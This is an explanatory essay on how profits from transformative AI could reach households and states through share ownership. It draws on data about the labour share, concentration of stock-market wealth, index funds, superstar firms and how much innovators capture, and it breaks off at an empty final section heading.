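# How the gains from transformative AI might be divided between shareholders and the public

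## How AI gains would reach a household through shares

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that can do most economically valuable work, with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution. It could greatly raise output while reducing employers' need for human workers, in which case much of the new income would go to the companies' owners. Many people already own a little of many companies through a pension or savings plan, and some countries own much more through state investment funds. If AI makes companies far richer, would a person with an index fund, or a country with a large state fund, share in the gains?

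Definitions of transformative AI vary in strictness. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) defines it as machines that do every economically valuable task better than people, without human help. The paper also quotes a 2016 definition by Holden Karnofsky, based only on consequences, which requires a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The question of how households would gain through shares arises even under a looser definition, in which AI does most work rather than all of it.

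Economists divide a country's income into the labour share, which workers receive as pay, and the capital share, which goes to the owners of machines, buildings, software and everything else productive besides labour. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025), an essay that much of the recent debate responds to, puts the capital share in rich countries historically between 20 and 40%. In American businesses outside farming, the labour share drifted down from 66.2% at the end of 1960 to 53.7% in the first quarter of 2026 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*). It reached a record low of 52.8% the next quarter (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). Across the whole economy, the capital share is lower and has moved less. AI may also have had little to do with the fall so far.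 Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, says the recent productivity gains predate AI (Roytburg, 2026, *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*).

### Shares, listed companies and index funds

A share is a small piece of a company, and its owner can gain from it in two ways. The company may pay out part of its profit in cash, as a dividend, or the price of the share may rise, which gives the owner a capital gain. Both ultimately depend on profit that the company already earns or that investors expect it to earn.

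Anyone with a brokerage account can buy shares in a listed company, because they trade on a public exchange. Shares in a private company are mostly open only to founders, staff and large or wealthy investors. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, became a listed company on November 19, 2026 through an initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of a company's shares on a public exchange. It raised $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion that the rocket company SpaceX had raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, is still private. It reportedly raised $11 billion from investors that same month at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, 2026), and it has delayed its IPO to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes'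 *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). So at the start of December 2026, an ordinary saver could invest in Anthropic directly but in OpenAI only indirectly, for example through Microsoft, a listed company that owns part of it.

An index fund holds all the shares in a published list, usually in proportion to each company's market value, which is the price of one share times the number of shares. The fund therefore owns the same fraction of every company on the list. If the listed companies are worth $50 trillion together, a fund with $50 billion to invest will own a thousandth of each, which is $1 billion of a company worth $1 trillion and $1 million of a company worth $1 billion. When one company's share price rises relative to the others, its weight in the fund rises automatically, so the fund doesn't have to guess the winner in advance. Holding a small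 piece of every listed company is diversified ownership. The saver gets the combined return of the companies on the list, but nothing from companies that are not on it.

### Why ownership matters more as AI replaces work

For most of modern history, a person could own no shares and still benefit from new machinery, because it made their work more valuable. Trammell and Patel use the example of a person who has only two hands, so a third hammer adds less than the first two did. As hammers accumulate, each one earns its owner less, and the labour needed to use them becomes more valuable. Capital and labour are complements in this example, so wages rise as owners accumulate more capital.

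Suppose capital becomes a substitute for labour because robots can do the work on their own, including building more robots. Each new robot then adds nearly as much output as the last, since it doesn't need a worker alongside it. Owners can keep accumulating robots without driving down their own returns, and a growing share of total income goes to them.

Economists measure the difference with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise 10% relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, σ is about 2. In the model of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI capital lowers labour's share of income if σ between labour and AI is above 1, raises it if σ is below 1, and does not change it if σ is exactly 1. Wages can still rise when labour's share falls. With the model's baseline numbers, 10% more AI capital raises wages by about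 0.35% and output by about 1.38%, so labour's share falls by about 1%.

Past evidence mostly suggests that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) is below 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found robust evidence for the United States that capital does not easily replace labour. They think AI will change this, and acknowledge that this would be a break with the historical record.

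How far the change might go depends on whether any essential task still needs people. In Growiec and colleagues' model, production requires both physical capital, such as computers and robots, and thinking, which either people or AI can supply. If AI stays a tool, or fully automates only some of the essential tasks, human thinking remains the scarce input and keeps a positive share of income in the long run. If AI can do all the essential tasks, the human share goes to zero and the capital share goes to one. Hardware owners are the long-run winners in that case. The share going to AI software rises at first, perhaps steeply, and then dwindles as computers and robots become the bottleneck.

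Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), a reply to Trammell and Patel, accepts that AI could raise the capital share but disputes the inference that the share would reach 100%. That would happen only if machines were perfect substitutes for people, leaving no task in which a human has even a comparative advantage, or if capital could grow without limit. For capital to grow without limit, its return would have to stay above what savers demand plus the cost of wear and obsolescence forever. Fast progress makes this harder because it turns last year's chips into poor investments. The capital share might therefore climb to 60 or 70% and stop.

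This objection seems right, and it matters a lot for whether wages will survive, but it matters less for the question about shares. Even a rise in the capital share from 30% to 60% would double the part of national income that people can get only by owning something or by having a claim on someone who does.

### From AI gains to a shareholder's income

Even then, a rise in capital income is not the same as a rise in the income of people with index funds. Take the total value that AI adds in a year, including what customers save through lower prices. The part of it that reaches some group of people through stocks is

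a × b × c

Here a is the fraction of the gains that becomes company profit, b is the fraction of that profit earned for holders of listed shares, and c is the fraction of listed shares that the group owns. The numbers in this example are invented. If a = 0.5, b = 0.6 and c = 0.1, the group gets 3% of the gains. If AI added $1 trillion, companies would earn $500 billion of it as profit, $300 billion of that profit would belong to holders of listed shares, and the group would get $30 billion.

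Because the terms are multiplied together, one small term is enough to make the product small. According to the Federal Reserve figures used in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026), the poorer half of American households held only 1.1% of household-owned shares in late 2025. Using that value for c reduces the 3% to about a third of 1%.

The first term is easy to overestimate. Gains that never become profit still go to somebody, and often to people with no shares. When AI suppliers compete hard, their customers get lower prices and better products; most of the growth that railways made possible went to the people who bought and sold the goods they carried, and not to the railways' owners. Other gains arrive as wages. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, build a model in which AI is itself the product of labour,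 and in which pay depends on a worker's relation to it:

- Workers whom AI can replace, such as routine coders and customer service staff, see their wages fall in absolute terms.
- Workers who are needed to build AI see their wages grow faster than the economy.
- Workers who do neither, such as nurses and many managers, see their wages keep pace with the economy.

When AI producers compete in this model, they make no profit, so a is zero and shareholders get nothing even as AI transforms the economy. This is partly because the model leaves out physical capital, so the zero is not a literal estimate. If a single company controls AI production, it makes a profit by raising its price. The higher price slows adoption, so a can be larger while total output is smaller.

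A government can also tax profits or high wages and spend the money on services or cash payments, which reach people whether or not they invest. Measuring a after company tax avoids counting the same dollar twice. Jackson and Kanik find that early in the transition even a monopolist's profits are too small to compensate the workers whom AI replaces, so the government would also have to tax the workers who gain most. Later, profits alone would be enough.

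The second term, b, falls below 1 mainly because private companies earn some of the profit, though listed companies that own stakes in them receive part of it. For a country, it also matters where the owners live. Growiec and colleagues allow for foreign ownership of capital and AI, and income on the foreign-owned part goes abroad. A country with no large AI companies of its own could use AI in every office and still send most of the profit abroad, unless its residents or state investment fund own shares in the foreign companies that earn it.

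c is a single number only when the group owns the same fraction of every company. Owning an index fund comes close to this, but a household with all its savings in one retailer's stock could do much better or much worse than average.

### Exposure to AI gains and transfers of AI gains

Someone who buys a share may also own part of the profit from AI without earning more than an ordinary return, because the price may already reflect the profit investors expect. Suppose (the numbers are invented again) that a share costs $100 and the company earns $5 a year for each share. Investors come to believe that AI will double this profit, so they bid the price up to $200, and the profit does rise to $10. Anyone who owned the share all along now has a share worth twice as much. A person who bought it at $200 earns 5% a year, the same as the share yielded before anyone was thinking about AI. Both have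 the same claim on the same company, but the later buyer would have earned more than 5% only if profits had risen further than investors expected.

Anthropic sold shares at $83 in its initial public offering. It came to market valued at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). On its first day of trading, the shares opened 34% higher, at $111.50, which put the company on course for a $2 trillion valuation, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Investors who got shares in the offering had that gain before the public could trade, and anyone who bought at the opening price paid about a third more for the same share of future profits.

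Buying shares at the market price gives a person exposure to AI gains but doesn't make them richer immediately, since they have only swapped, say, $1,000 in cash for $1,000 in shares. They will do well if companies earn more than investors expected and badly if they earn less. In a transfer, by contrast, a person receives shares or money without paying and is richer at once, at someone else's expense.

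Discussions of public ownership often confuse exposure to shares with a transfer of wealth, perhaps because the resulting portfolios can look identical. A government that borrows $100 billion to buy an index fund gains exposure but also takes on debt. If it instead requires companies to issue it $100 billion of new shares for free, it receives a transfer from existing shareholders. Taxing capital and paying out the proceeds in cash is also a transfer. In the model of Growiec and colleagues, this policy can produce the same spread of after-tax incomes as giving everyone a stake in the capital, although they suspect that owners would try harder to avoid the tax.

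Workers whose jobs AI threatens might still reasonably want to own shares that pay off if AI companies do far better than expected, since that could also be when those workers lose their wages. But buying shares requires savings, and about a quarter of Americans have no net wealth.

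## Why a few stocks produce most stock market wealth

People with savings still have to choose which shares to buy. Over the past century most American stocks were poor investments, even though the market as a whole was an excellent one. In *One Hundred Years in the U.S. Stock Markets* (2026), Hendrik Bessembinder, a finance professor at Arizona State University, studied every common stock on the main American exchanges from January 1926 to December 2025, a total of 29,754 stocks issued by 29,081 firms. He compared them with Treasury bills, which are short-term loans to the US government and about as safe as an investment can be.

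Over a hundred years, the market returned 10.1% a year, enough to turn a dollar into about $15,000 with dividends reinvested. Treasury bills returned 3.3% a year, enough to turn a dollar into about $25. But the median stock lost 6.9% over its time on the market, and only 48.2% of stocks gained anything. The mean return across stocks was 30,621%. This pattern, in which a few stocks gain so much that the mean far exceeds the median, is called return skewness.

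Most stocks were listed for only a small part of the century. *Do Stocks Outperform Treasury Bills?* (Bessembinder, 2018), which began this line of research, found that half of all stocks had been listed for seven and a half years or less, and only 36 for the full 90 years to 2016. Over a hundred years, annual returns that would be unremarkable in a single year compounded into very large gains. The tobacco company Altria, the best performer of the century, returned 16.53% a year and turned $1 into $4.4 million. Vulcan Materials, which sells sand and gravel, returned 14.03% a year and turned $1 into about $500,000.

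### Measuring the gains in dollars

Percentage returns give a tiny company the same weight as Apple, so they can't show where most of the money came from. Bessembinder therefore also calculates shareholder wealth creation, the dollar amount that a company's shareholders as a group gained beyond what Treasury bills would have paid them. For each month, the calculation takes the company's market value at the start of the month, I, and multiplies it by the gap between the stock's return, R, and the Treasury bill return, Rf:

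wealth created in the month = I × (R − Rf)

If a company is worth $100 billion and its stock returns 3% in a month when Treasury bills return 0.3%, its shareholders earn $2.7 billion more than they would have from Treasury bills. Bessembinder compounds each month's amount at Treasury bill rates to the end of the study period, then adds the results. Months in which the stock did worse than Treasury bills count as negative.

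General Motors shows why the dollar measure can differ so much from the percentage return. Its shares fell from $93 to 61 cents in less than a decade before they left the exchange in June 2009, after the company filed for bankruptcy. If they had fallen to zero, a shareholder who had reinvested every dividend in the company would have had a lifetime return of −100%. But General Motors had by then paid more than $64 billion in dividends, which shareholders could spend or invest elsewhere. It created $425 billion in shareholder wealth, the eighth highest total of any company up to 2016.

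By this measure, 59.1% of firms left their shareholders a total of $10.67 trillion worse off than Treasury bills would have. Another 37.15% together beat Treasury bills by just enough to offset that loss. The remaining 1,082 firms, 3.72% of the total, account for the entire net gain of $91 trillion.

The gains of the top 1,082 firms equal the net total for the whole market because the gains and losses of the other 96% cancel out. Many of those other firms still made money, and about 41% of all firms beat Treasury bills. Even before losses are subtracted, the gains are very concentrated, since the top 1,082 firms made about nine-tenths of everything that the successful firms gained. Just two firms account for 10% of the net total and eight for a quarter of it, according to Robin Powell, a financial journalist who writes for an investment adviser that recommends index funds. Apple created the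 most wealth, $5.02 trillion, followed by Nvidia with $4.58 trillion and Microsoft with $4.03 trillion. Alphabet was fourth with $3.57 trillion, and Amazon fifth with $2.27 trillion.

### Growing concentration

Fewer firms now account for half of the wealth than when Bessembinder first did the calculation.

| Period | Firms listed | Net wealth creation | Firms that made half of it | As a share of all firms |
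|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1926–2016 | 25,383 | $42.61 trillion | 89 | 0.35% |
| 2017–2025 | 7,820 | $48.36 trillion | 13 | 0.17% |
| 1926–2025 | 29,081 | $90.96 trillion | 46 | 0.16% |

The last nine years could change the century's total so much because they created more wealth in dollars than all the years before them. This is partly because the market was already very large in 2017, and a 10% rise adds more dollars to a large market than to a small one.

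The 13 firms of the latest period, out of 7,820 listed, are almost the same proportion as the 46 firms of the whole century, out of 29,081. Still, nine years is a short time for so few firms to create so much of the wealth. The top 30 firms made 61.2% of the wealth created after 2016, compared with 31.1% for the top 30 of the earlier period. Nvidia, which designs chips for AI, alone made 9.32% of the later total, while the largest share for any firm up to 2016 was Exxon Mobil's 2.89%.

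AI can't be the whole explanation, since concentration was rising before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. An earlier update, *Wealth Creation in the U.S. Public Stock Markets 1926 to 2019* (Bessembinder 2020), found that five firms accounted for 22% of the net wealth created from 2017 to 2019. The figures through 2025 also depend on share prices at the end of that year. Most of Nvidia's $4.58 trillion is the market value of its shares, not cash its shareholders have received. If the profits that investors expect don't arrive, a later update could show less concentration.

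The pattern also holds outside the United States. Bessembinder, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied about 64,000 stocks worldwide from 1990 to 2020 in *Long-term shareholder returns*. They found that 55.2% of American stocks and 57.4% of other stocks did worse than Treasury bills. Of 63,785 firms, 159 accounted for half of the $75.7 trillion in net wealth created, and 1,526 (2.4%) accounted for all of it. Outside the United States, 1.41% of firms accounted for all the net gains.

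The five biggest winners in the global study were Apple, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and the Chinese technology company Tencent. A Greek saver who bought every stock on the Athens exchange would have owned none of them. In most countries, owning a piece of every company at home is therefore not enough to share in the largest gains, whether the owner is a saver or a state investment fund.

### How compounding produces skewness

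A stock can lose at most 100% of its value, but its potential gains have no limit. This is part of the reason for the skewness, but compounding would produce it even if good and bad years were symmetrical. In Bessembinder's simplest example, a stock either gains 20% or loses 20% in each period, with equal probability. After two periods, it has a 25% chance of being up 44%, a 50% chance of being down 4%, and a 25% chance of being down 36%. The average return is still zero, but the median is −4%, and the chance of having lost money is 75%.

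The 4% loss arises because the 20% fall applies to a higher price than the 20% rise, whichever comes first (1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96). Larger swings cause much larger losses. A stock that gains 40% and then loses 40% is down 16% after two years, or about 8% a year. So a stock this volatile needs expected growth of around 8% a year for the typical investor to break even.

A standard model of stock prices makes this more exact. It assumes that returns are lognormal, which means that the logarithm of the amount that $1 grows to follows a bell curve. Logarithms are convenient here because they turn the multiplication of yearly returns into addition. If a stock has expected growth g and yearly volatility σ (the standard deviation of its logarithmic return), then after T years

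mean multiple = (1 + g)^T

median multiple = (1 + g)^T × e^(−σ²T/2)

A stock with expected growth of 8% a year and volatility of 40%, held for 30 years, multiplies an investment by 1.08^30 ≈ 10.1 on average. The median multiple is 10.1 × e^(−0.16 × 30/2) = 10.1 × e^(−2.4) ≈ 0.91. An investment of $1,000 therefore grows to $10,100 on average, but half of such stocks turn it into $910 or less. On a logarithmic scale, the mean is σ√T/2 ≈ 1.1 standard deviations above the median, and only about 14% of a bell curve lies beyond that point, so about one stock in seven reaches the mean. Among a large number of such stocks with independent returns, the best 1% would end up with about 45% of the total value.

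Every stock in this example starts with the same prospects, so luck alone can produce an extreme concentration of winners. The model's returns are even more skewed than real ones. When Bessembinder and colleagues simulated lognormal returns using the average return, volatility and length of listing of real stocks, only 38.0% of the simulated stocks beat Treasury bills over their lifetimes, compared with 43.2% of the real ones. The researchers don't know why, but suggest that changes in volatility over time or a relationship between one month's return and the next could explain the difference.

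Compounding seems enough to explain why most stocks do worse than average, but it doesn't explain why concentration has risen since 2016. One possible reason is that a few highly productive firms are taking a growing share of their industries' sales and profits, though Bessembinder does not endorse any particular explanation.

### What an owner gains from breadth

An index fund that holds every listed stock will include the winners, but an investor who picks a smaller number at random probably won't. Of the 7,820 firms listed at some point in 2017–2025, 13 produced half of the net wealth. A random portfolio of 100 of these firms would contain on average 100 × 13/7,820 ≈ 0.17 of those 13, and about 85% of such portfolios would contain none.

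Real investors don't choose stocks at random. Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon were all among the top 14 wealth creators by the end of 2016, so someone who bought famous, successful companies would have owned them. But General Electric and IBM ranked above Alphabet and Amazon, and Nvidia was not in the top 50.

Missing the top 13 firms is also less harmful than it sounds. In the 2018 study, Bessembinder simulated portfolios by drawing stocks at random each month, weighting them by market value and compounding the monthly returns. The results after ten years were as follows.

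| Stocks in the portfolio | Mean return | Median return | Beat Treasury bills | Beat the whole market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 245% | 28% | 48% | 29% |
| 5 | 192% | 124% | 72% | 41% |
| 25 | 182% | 140% | 87% | 45% |
| 100 | 178% | 138% | 93% | 48% |

In the simulation, a portfolio of 100 stocks did nearly as well as the market in most respects. But the simulation understates the risk of holding a small portfolio, because it draws new stocks every month, which lets good and bad luck average out. Results would probably vary more among fixed sets of 100 stocks held for ten years.

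Holding more stocks makes a return near the average much more likely, because it reduces volatility. It does not raise the average itself. The mean here is highest for a single stock, probably because a random pick is often a small company, and small companies have had higher average returns than large ones. The American market's volatility from 1926 to 2016 was 5.4% a month, or about 19% a year. With that volatility and the same expected growth of 8% a year for 30 years, the lognormal formula still gives a mean multiple of 10.1, but the median rises from 0.91 to about 6, and the chance of losing money falls from 52% to 4%. Some skewness remains, so even the owner of an index fund is more likely to end up below the mean than above it.

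Holding many stocks suits a household that wants shares as protection against losing its income from work, because a small chance of great wealth is a poor substitute for a wage. Other investors may have reason to hold fewer. Somebody who could reliably identify the next Nvidia would gain enormously from buying only that stock, and Bessembinder notes that an investor who likes a small chance of a very large gain can rationally accept worse odds of beating the market. But people seem to overrate their chances. Over the full 90 years, a strategy of holding one random stock each month beat the market in only 4% of simulations. Powell reports that when Bessembinder asked other finance professors to guess this figure, they guessed above 50%.

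### Why concentration does not hurt an index holder, and the risk it adds

An index fund's return depends on the total gain of all the companies it holds, however that gain is divided among them. So if a few companies create most of the wealth, the money the fund invests in the others is not necessarily wasted.

Two hypothetical markets each have 100 companies worth $1 billion apiece. In the first market, every company doubles in value. In the second, 99 companies stay at $1 billion and one grows to $101 billion. Both markets end up worth $200 billion, and a fund that owns 1% of every company in either market goes from $1 billion to $2 billion. An investor who split $1 billion equally among ten companies picked at random would also double it in the first market, but in the second would have a 90% chance of gaining nothing and a 10% chance of ending up with $11 billion.

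The second market's fund now has just over half its money in a single company. If that company loses half its value, the fund loses about a quarter of its own. If one company in the first market loses half its value, that market's fund loses 0.5%.

Real index funds are moving towards the second case. Cambridge Associates' *Has Artificial Intelligence Made Market Concentration Less Risky?* (2026) puts the ten largest American companies at about 25% of the MSCI All Country World Index, a widely used list of companies from rich and developing countries. American companies make up roughly 64% of the index, up from 42% in 2010. If the top ten lost half their value and nothing else changed, a fund tracking the index would lose about 12.5%.

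The loss would probably be larger, because other companies' shares would fall too. Cambridge Associates, which advises institutional investors, points out that the recent winners now include chipmakers, industrial companies and electricity suppliers, but that many of them depend on the same boom in AI spending. A fund can own thousands of companies and still have a large part of its value depend on whether that spending pays off.

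An investor can reduce this risk by selling some of the winners as they grow and buying more of everything else, but this leaves a smaller stake in any company that keeps growing. Bessembinder and colleagues note that investors can't all do this at once, because someone has to buy the winners that others sell. If the public collectively owned the whole market, it would have to bear the risk.

### From past winners to AI companies

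The lognormal formula suggests that holding a broad portfolio would matter even more if AI made companies' fortunes less predictable. The formula squares volatility, so raising it from 40% to 50% a year would cut the median multiple after 30 years from 0.91 to about 0.24, with the mean unchanged. Whether AI will make individual stocks more volatile is uncertain, but it could plausibly make some established businesses worthless while others grow very quickly.

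It is also hard to know which industry to bet on. Technology firms had created more wealth than any other group by 2019, $9.0 trillion of the $47.4 trillion total. But telecommunications, energy and healthcare firms had also created a larger share of the wealth than their share of the number of firms. A saver who buys only AI developers could miss the gains if they go to chipmakers, power companies or businesses that use AI well. In an interview published by Advisor Perspectives (2023), Bessembinder was confident that a few firms would dominate the next 30 years but couldn't say which ones.

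The historical evidence has two limits. It comes from markets that did well overall, and owning every company doesn't protect investors if the whole market does poorly. It also covers companies only while they are listed. The global study measures each company's returns from the first month-end price after listing, so it leaves out what founders and early investors gained before then, as well as any jump in the first days of trading. The data therefore support buying all listed companies over picking a few, but they can't show how much of the wealth from AI will reach listed companies.

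Bessembinder closes the 2026 paper by asking whether AI will strengthen the tendency towards "winner take all" outcomes, or whether its wide adoption will let a larger number of specialised firms thrive. For the owner of an index fund, the answer matters less than the total profit of listed companies. A thousand moderately successful companies could provide the same return as one giant, if the fund can buy in before most of the gains have happened.

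## Which companies would earn the profits from AI

The fraction of AI's gains that becomes company profit, a, depends largely on how strongly companies compete. Many American industries have become more concentrated in a few very productive companies since the 1980s, so there is some evidence about how concentration affects profits and wages.

### How superstar firms lower the labour share

A superstar firm is a highly productive firm that takes a large and growing share of its industry's sales and profits. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, argue that the growth of these firms explains much of the fall in the American labour share. They start with the labour share of a single firm, S, which is the fraction of the value it adds that it pays to its workers:

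S = α / m

Here α is how strongly output responds to labour. If 1% more labour produces 0.7% more output, α is 0.7. The markup, m, is the price of the product divided by the cost of making one more unit. A firm with α = 0.7 that sells at cost (m = 1) pays 70% of its value added to workers. If it charges 40% above cost (m = 1.4), it pays them 50%.

The most productive firms tend to have the highest markups, because their costs are low and they don't have to pass all of the savings on to customers. Suppose workers receive 70% of value added at an industry's ordinary firms and 50% at its most productive firm. If that firm produces 20% of the industry's value added, the industry's labour share is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 50% = 66%. If customers move to that firm until it produces 60%, the labour share falls to 58%, although no firm has cut wages or raised its markup.

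Foreign competition or price-comparison websites might make customers more sensitive to price, so that they move to the firm with the lowest costs. Tougher competition can therefore make an industry more concentrated. But it also forces each firm to lower its markup, which raises the labour share inside the firm. In the model, the industry's labour share falls only if productivity is more unequal among firms than in a Pareto distribution, the curve economists usually assume. With an exact Pareto distribution, the two effects cancel and the industry's labour share stays the same.

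To learn which effect was larger, Autor and colleagues used the US Economic Census, which surveys businesses every five years. Their data cover 1982 to 2012 and include 676 industries in six sectors that account for about 80% of American employment and output. They separated the average change at surviving firms, counting every firm equally, from the effect of business moving between firms.

In manufacturing, payroll fell by 16.1 percentage points as a share of value added. Only 2.9 points of this came from a fall in the average surviving firm's own share, while 13.2 points came from business moving to surviving firms with lower labour shares. The effects of firms closing and opening cancelled out. When the researchers counted benefits such as health insurance as well as pay, the total fall was 18.5 points, of which 0.2 came from the fall at the average surviving firm.

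### Disputes over superstar firms and markups

The pattern is much clearer in manufacturing than elsewhere. The census has no reliable figures for value added in the other five sectors, so Autor and colleagues used the ratio of payroll to sales. Business moved towards firms with a low ratio in every sector, but the ratio rose at the average firm in all five. In wholesale trade, the two changes were 4.6 and 4.7 points in opposite directions, so the sector's overall ratio hardly changed.

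Rising concentration also directly accounts for little of the fall in the labour share. In manufacturing, industries where the top four firms' share of sales rose by 10 points more saw the labour share fall by about 1.5 points more. The top four's share rose by only about one point every five years, so this would explain about 0.9 points of the 16.1-point fall over 30 years. Either the top four's share is a poor measure of how business moved towards superstar firms, or other causes explain most of the fall. The relationship was almost twice as strong in high-tech industries, which is some reason to expect it in AI.

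The results also depend on how researchers divide the change in workers' share of revenue between changes within firms and business moving between firms. Using older methods, which give more weight to what happens inside large firms, researchers still attribute much of the change to business moving between firms. But they also find that the biggest firms paid workers a smaller share of their revenue as their industries became more concentrated.

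Economists also disagree about why the large firms grew. Some blame weak enforcement of competition law, which would mean that customers paid for the higher profits. Autor and colleagues doubt that this is the main cause, because concentration rose fastest in industries where productivity and patents grew rapidly, and because trends were similar in Europe, where regulators were stricter. They accept that weak enforcement may matter in some industries, such as healthcare.

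The evidence on markups fits the superstar account, though the size of the increase is somewhat uncertain. Autor and colleagues find, by one of their methods, that the average markup in manufacturing, weighted towards larger firms, rose from about 1.2 in 1982 to 1.8 in 2012. The median markup was flat or fell in some versions. De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger found that markups among listed American companies rose from 1.2 in 1980 to 1.6 in 2016.

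Researchers can't directly observe the cost of producing one more unit, so they infer it from what firms spend. Census data leave out some fixed costs, such as investment in software, and large firms probably have more of these costs, which makes their markups look too high. Weighting firms by their inputs instead of their output roughly halves the rise in markups in the simplest estimate.

A high markup also doesn't guarantee a high profit. A software company can sell a program for a hundred times what an extra copy costs to make and still lose money once it has paid its programmers. AI developers are in a similar position, because they have to pay to train a model before they can sell access to it.

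### Whether AI favours large firms

The cost structure of AI models can produce either a very profitable monopoly or a group of developers that all lose money. Suppose a model costs $10 billion to train and $1 per unit of use to run (the numbers are invented). A developer that sells 10 billion units breaks even at a price of $2. If five developers each train such a model and split the same customers equally, each needs to charge $6 to break even. That difference favours a market with one or two sellers. But once all five have paid for training, each can win customers by cutting its price towards $1, and at that price none of them recovers its $10 billion.

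*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) describes further advantages of companies that already own a cloud business. They can reserve scarce chips for themselves, spread fixed costs over many services and build their own models into software that customers already use. They can also give start-ups credit to spend on their cloud, which keeps potential rivals dependent on them. Industry produced nearly 90% of notable new AI models in 2024, up from 60% in 2023.

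Several things work against concentration. Running a model is getting cheaper, smaller models can do more, and a new company can rent computing power instead of building a data centre. Developers of open-weight models publish the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. Marciniak notes that the gap between leading closed and open-weight models narrowed substantially on several benchmarks in 2024. By late 2026 the best open-weight models were some months behind the leading closed ones. This limits what a developer can charge for last year's capabilities, though it may still be able to charge a lot for the newest ones.

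Customers can also switch developers, unless their data and software tie them to one. If switching stays easy, developers would have to keep spending on new models just to hold on to customers, and much of their revenue would go to chipmakers and electricity suppliers.

The best evidence on companies that use AI predates ChatGPT. *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2024) used job histories for 535 million people worldwide and 180 million job advertisements to measure how many AI specialists American listed companies employed. Between 2010 and 2018, a one-standard-deviation larger increase in a company's proportion of AI workers went with 19.5% more growth in sales, 18.1% in employment and 22.3% in market value.

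Successful companies might simply have had more money to spend on AI. To account for this, the researchers looked at which firms had long hired from universities that turned out to be strong in AI research, since those firms could later recruit specialists more easily. These old hiring links predicted extra growth, which matched the direction of the main result.

The growth was much stronger among firms that were already large, and industries that invested more in AI became more concentrated. Census data, which include private companies, also show the four largest firms gaining market share in these industries. Babina and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the rise in concentration, since the industries that invested more in it may have differed in other ways.

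These firms didn't behave quite like the superstar firms that Autor and colleagues described. Their sales and employment grew at nearly the same rate, and the researchers found no effect on sales per worker or productivity. AI seems to have made the firms bigger by helping them develop more products, with little sign that it replaced their workers. The next decade could be quite different, because a company can now get a lot out of AI without employing specialists, and recent models can do far more of the work themselves.

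More recent figures mostly measure share prices, which reflect expected profits. According to the British magazine Prospect, the "Magnificent Seven", a group of very large American technology companies, made up roughly a third of the value of the S&P 500 index of large American companies in mid-2026, up from just over a fifth in 2022. All seven are profitable, but they earn most of their profits from older businesses such as phones, software and online retail.

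### How much innovators keep

Innovators have usually kept very little of the value they create. William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale University, estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators captured about 2.2% of the value of innovation in American businesses outside farming from 1948 to 2001. He counted only profit above an ordinary return on capital, and estimated how much of the benefit of rising productivity went into such profit instead of lower prices. Innovators captured around 7% of the gains at first, and competitors eroded that share by about 20% a year.

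A simplified calculation shows why the total is so low. If an innovation brings the same benefit every year, the innovator captures a fraction s at first, this fraction shrinks at a rate e, and people discount the future at a rate d, then

innovator's share of the total value = s × d / (d + e)

With s = 7%, e = 20% and d = 9%, the innovator keeps about 2.2% of the gains. If an AI developer could capture 30% at first (s) and lost only 5% of that a year (e), it would keep about 19% with the same d. Secrecy or a lasting shortage of chips might make this possible, as might using the best models internally instead of selling access to them, which would make them harder for competitors to copy. Easy copying and open-weight models would reduce the share.

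Railways benefited other people more than their owners. Donaldson and Hornbeck, in *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (2016), estimated that removing all American railways in 1890 would have cut the value of the country's farmland by 60%. Farmers could earn more from land near a railway because they could sell their crops in distant markets, and the railways captured only part of this gain through their charges. Much of the gain went to landowners rather than consumers, because land was scarce and the railways made it more useful. Owners of power plants or data centre sites could benefit from AI in a similar way.

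The fibre-optic boom of the late 1990s was worse for many investors. According to Marciniak, annual capital spending by listed American telecommunications companies rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, then fell to $49 billion in 2002. WorldCom, Global Crossing and many smaller companies failed, but their cables became part of the later internet. AI chips lose their value faster than cables, so less would be left for others to use after a crash. But profitable companies with large cash flows are paying for much of the AI investment, whereas many telecommunications companies relied on debt.

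Nordhaus's 2% leaves out the ordinary return on capital, which a includes, so it is not an estimate of a. Shareholders in a data-centre company would receive income from AI even if the company had invented nothing and earned no more than a typical business, though they would first have had to pay for the data centre.

The capital share gives a better idea of how large a could be. Suppose an economy's income doubles from $100 billion to $200 billion. If the capital share stays at 30%, capital income rises from $30 billion to $60 billion, so owners of capital receive 30% of the gain. If the capital share rises to 60%, capital income reaches $120 billion, and owners receive 90%. Workers' income still grows, but only from $70 billion to $80 billion.

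These figures are upper limits for a, because capital income also includes rent, interest and money needed to replace worn-out equipment. National income also excludes some benefits to consumers, such as the value of free services. If AI is like past technologies, a is therefore probably below 0.3. But it could be well above 0.5 if AI replaces most labour, even if competition leaves developers with almost no extra profit.

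### Four destinations for the profit

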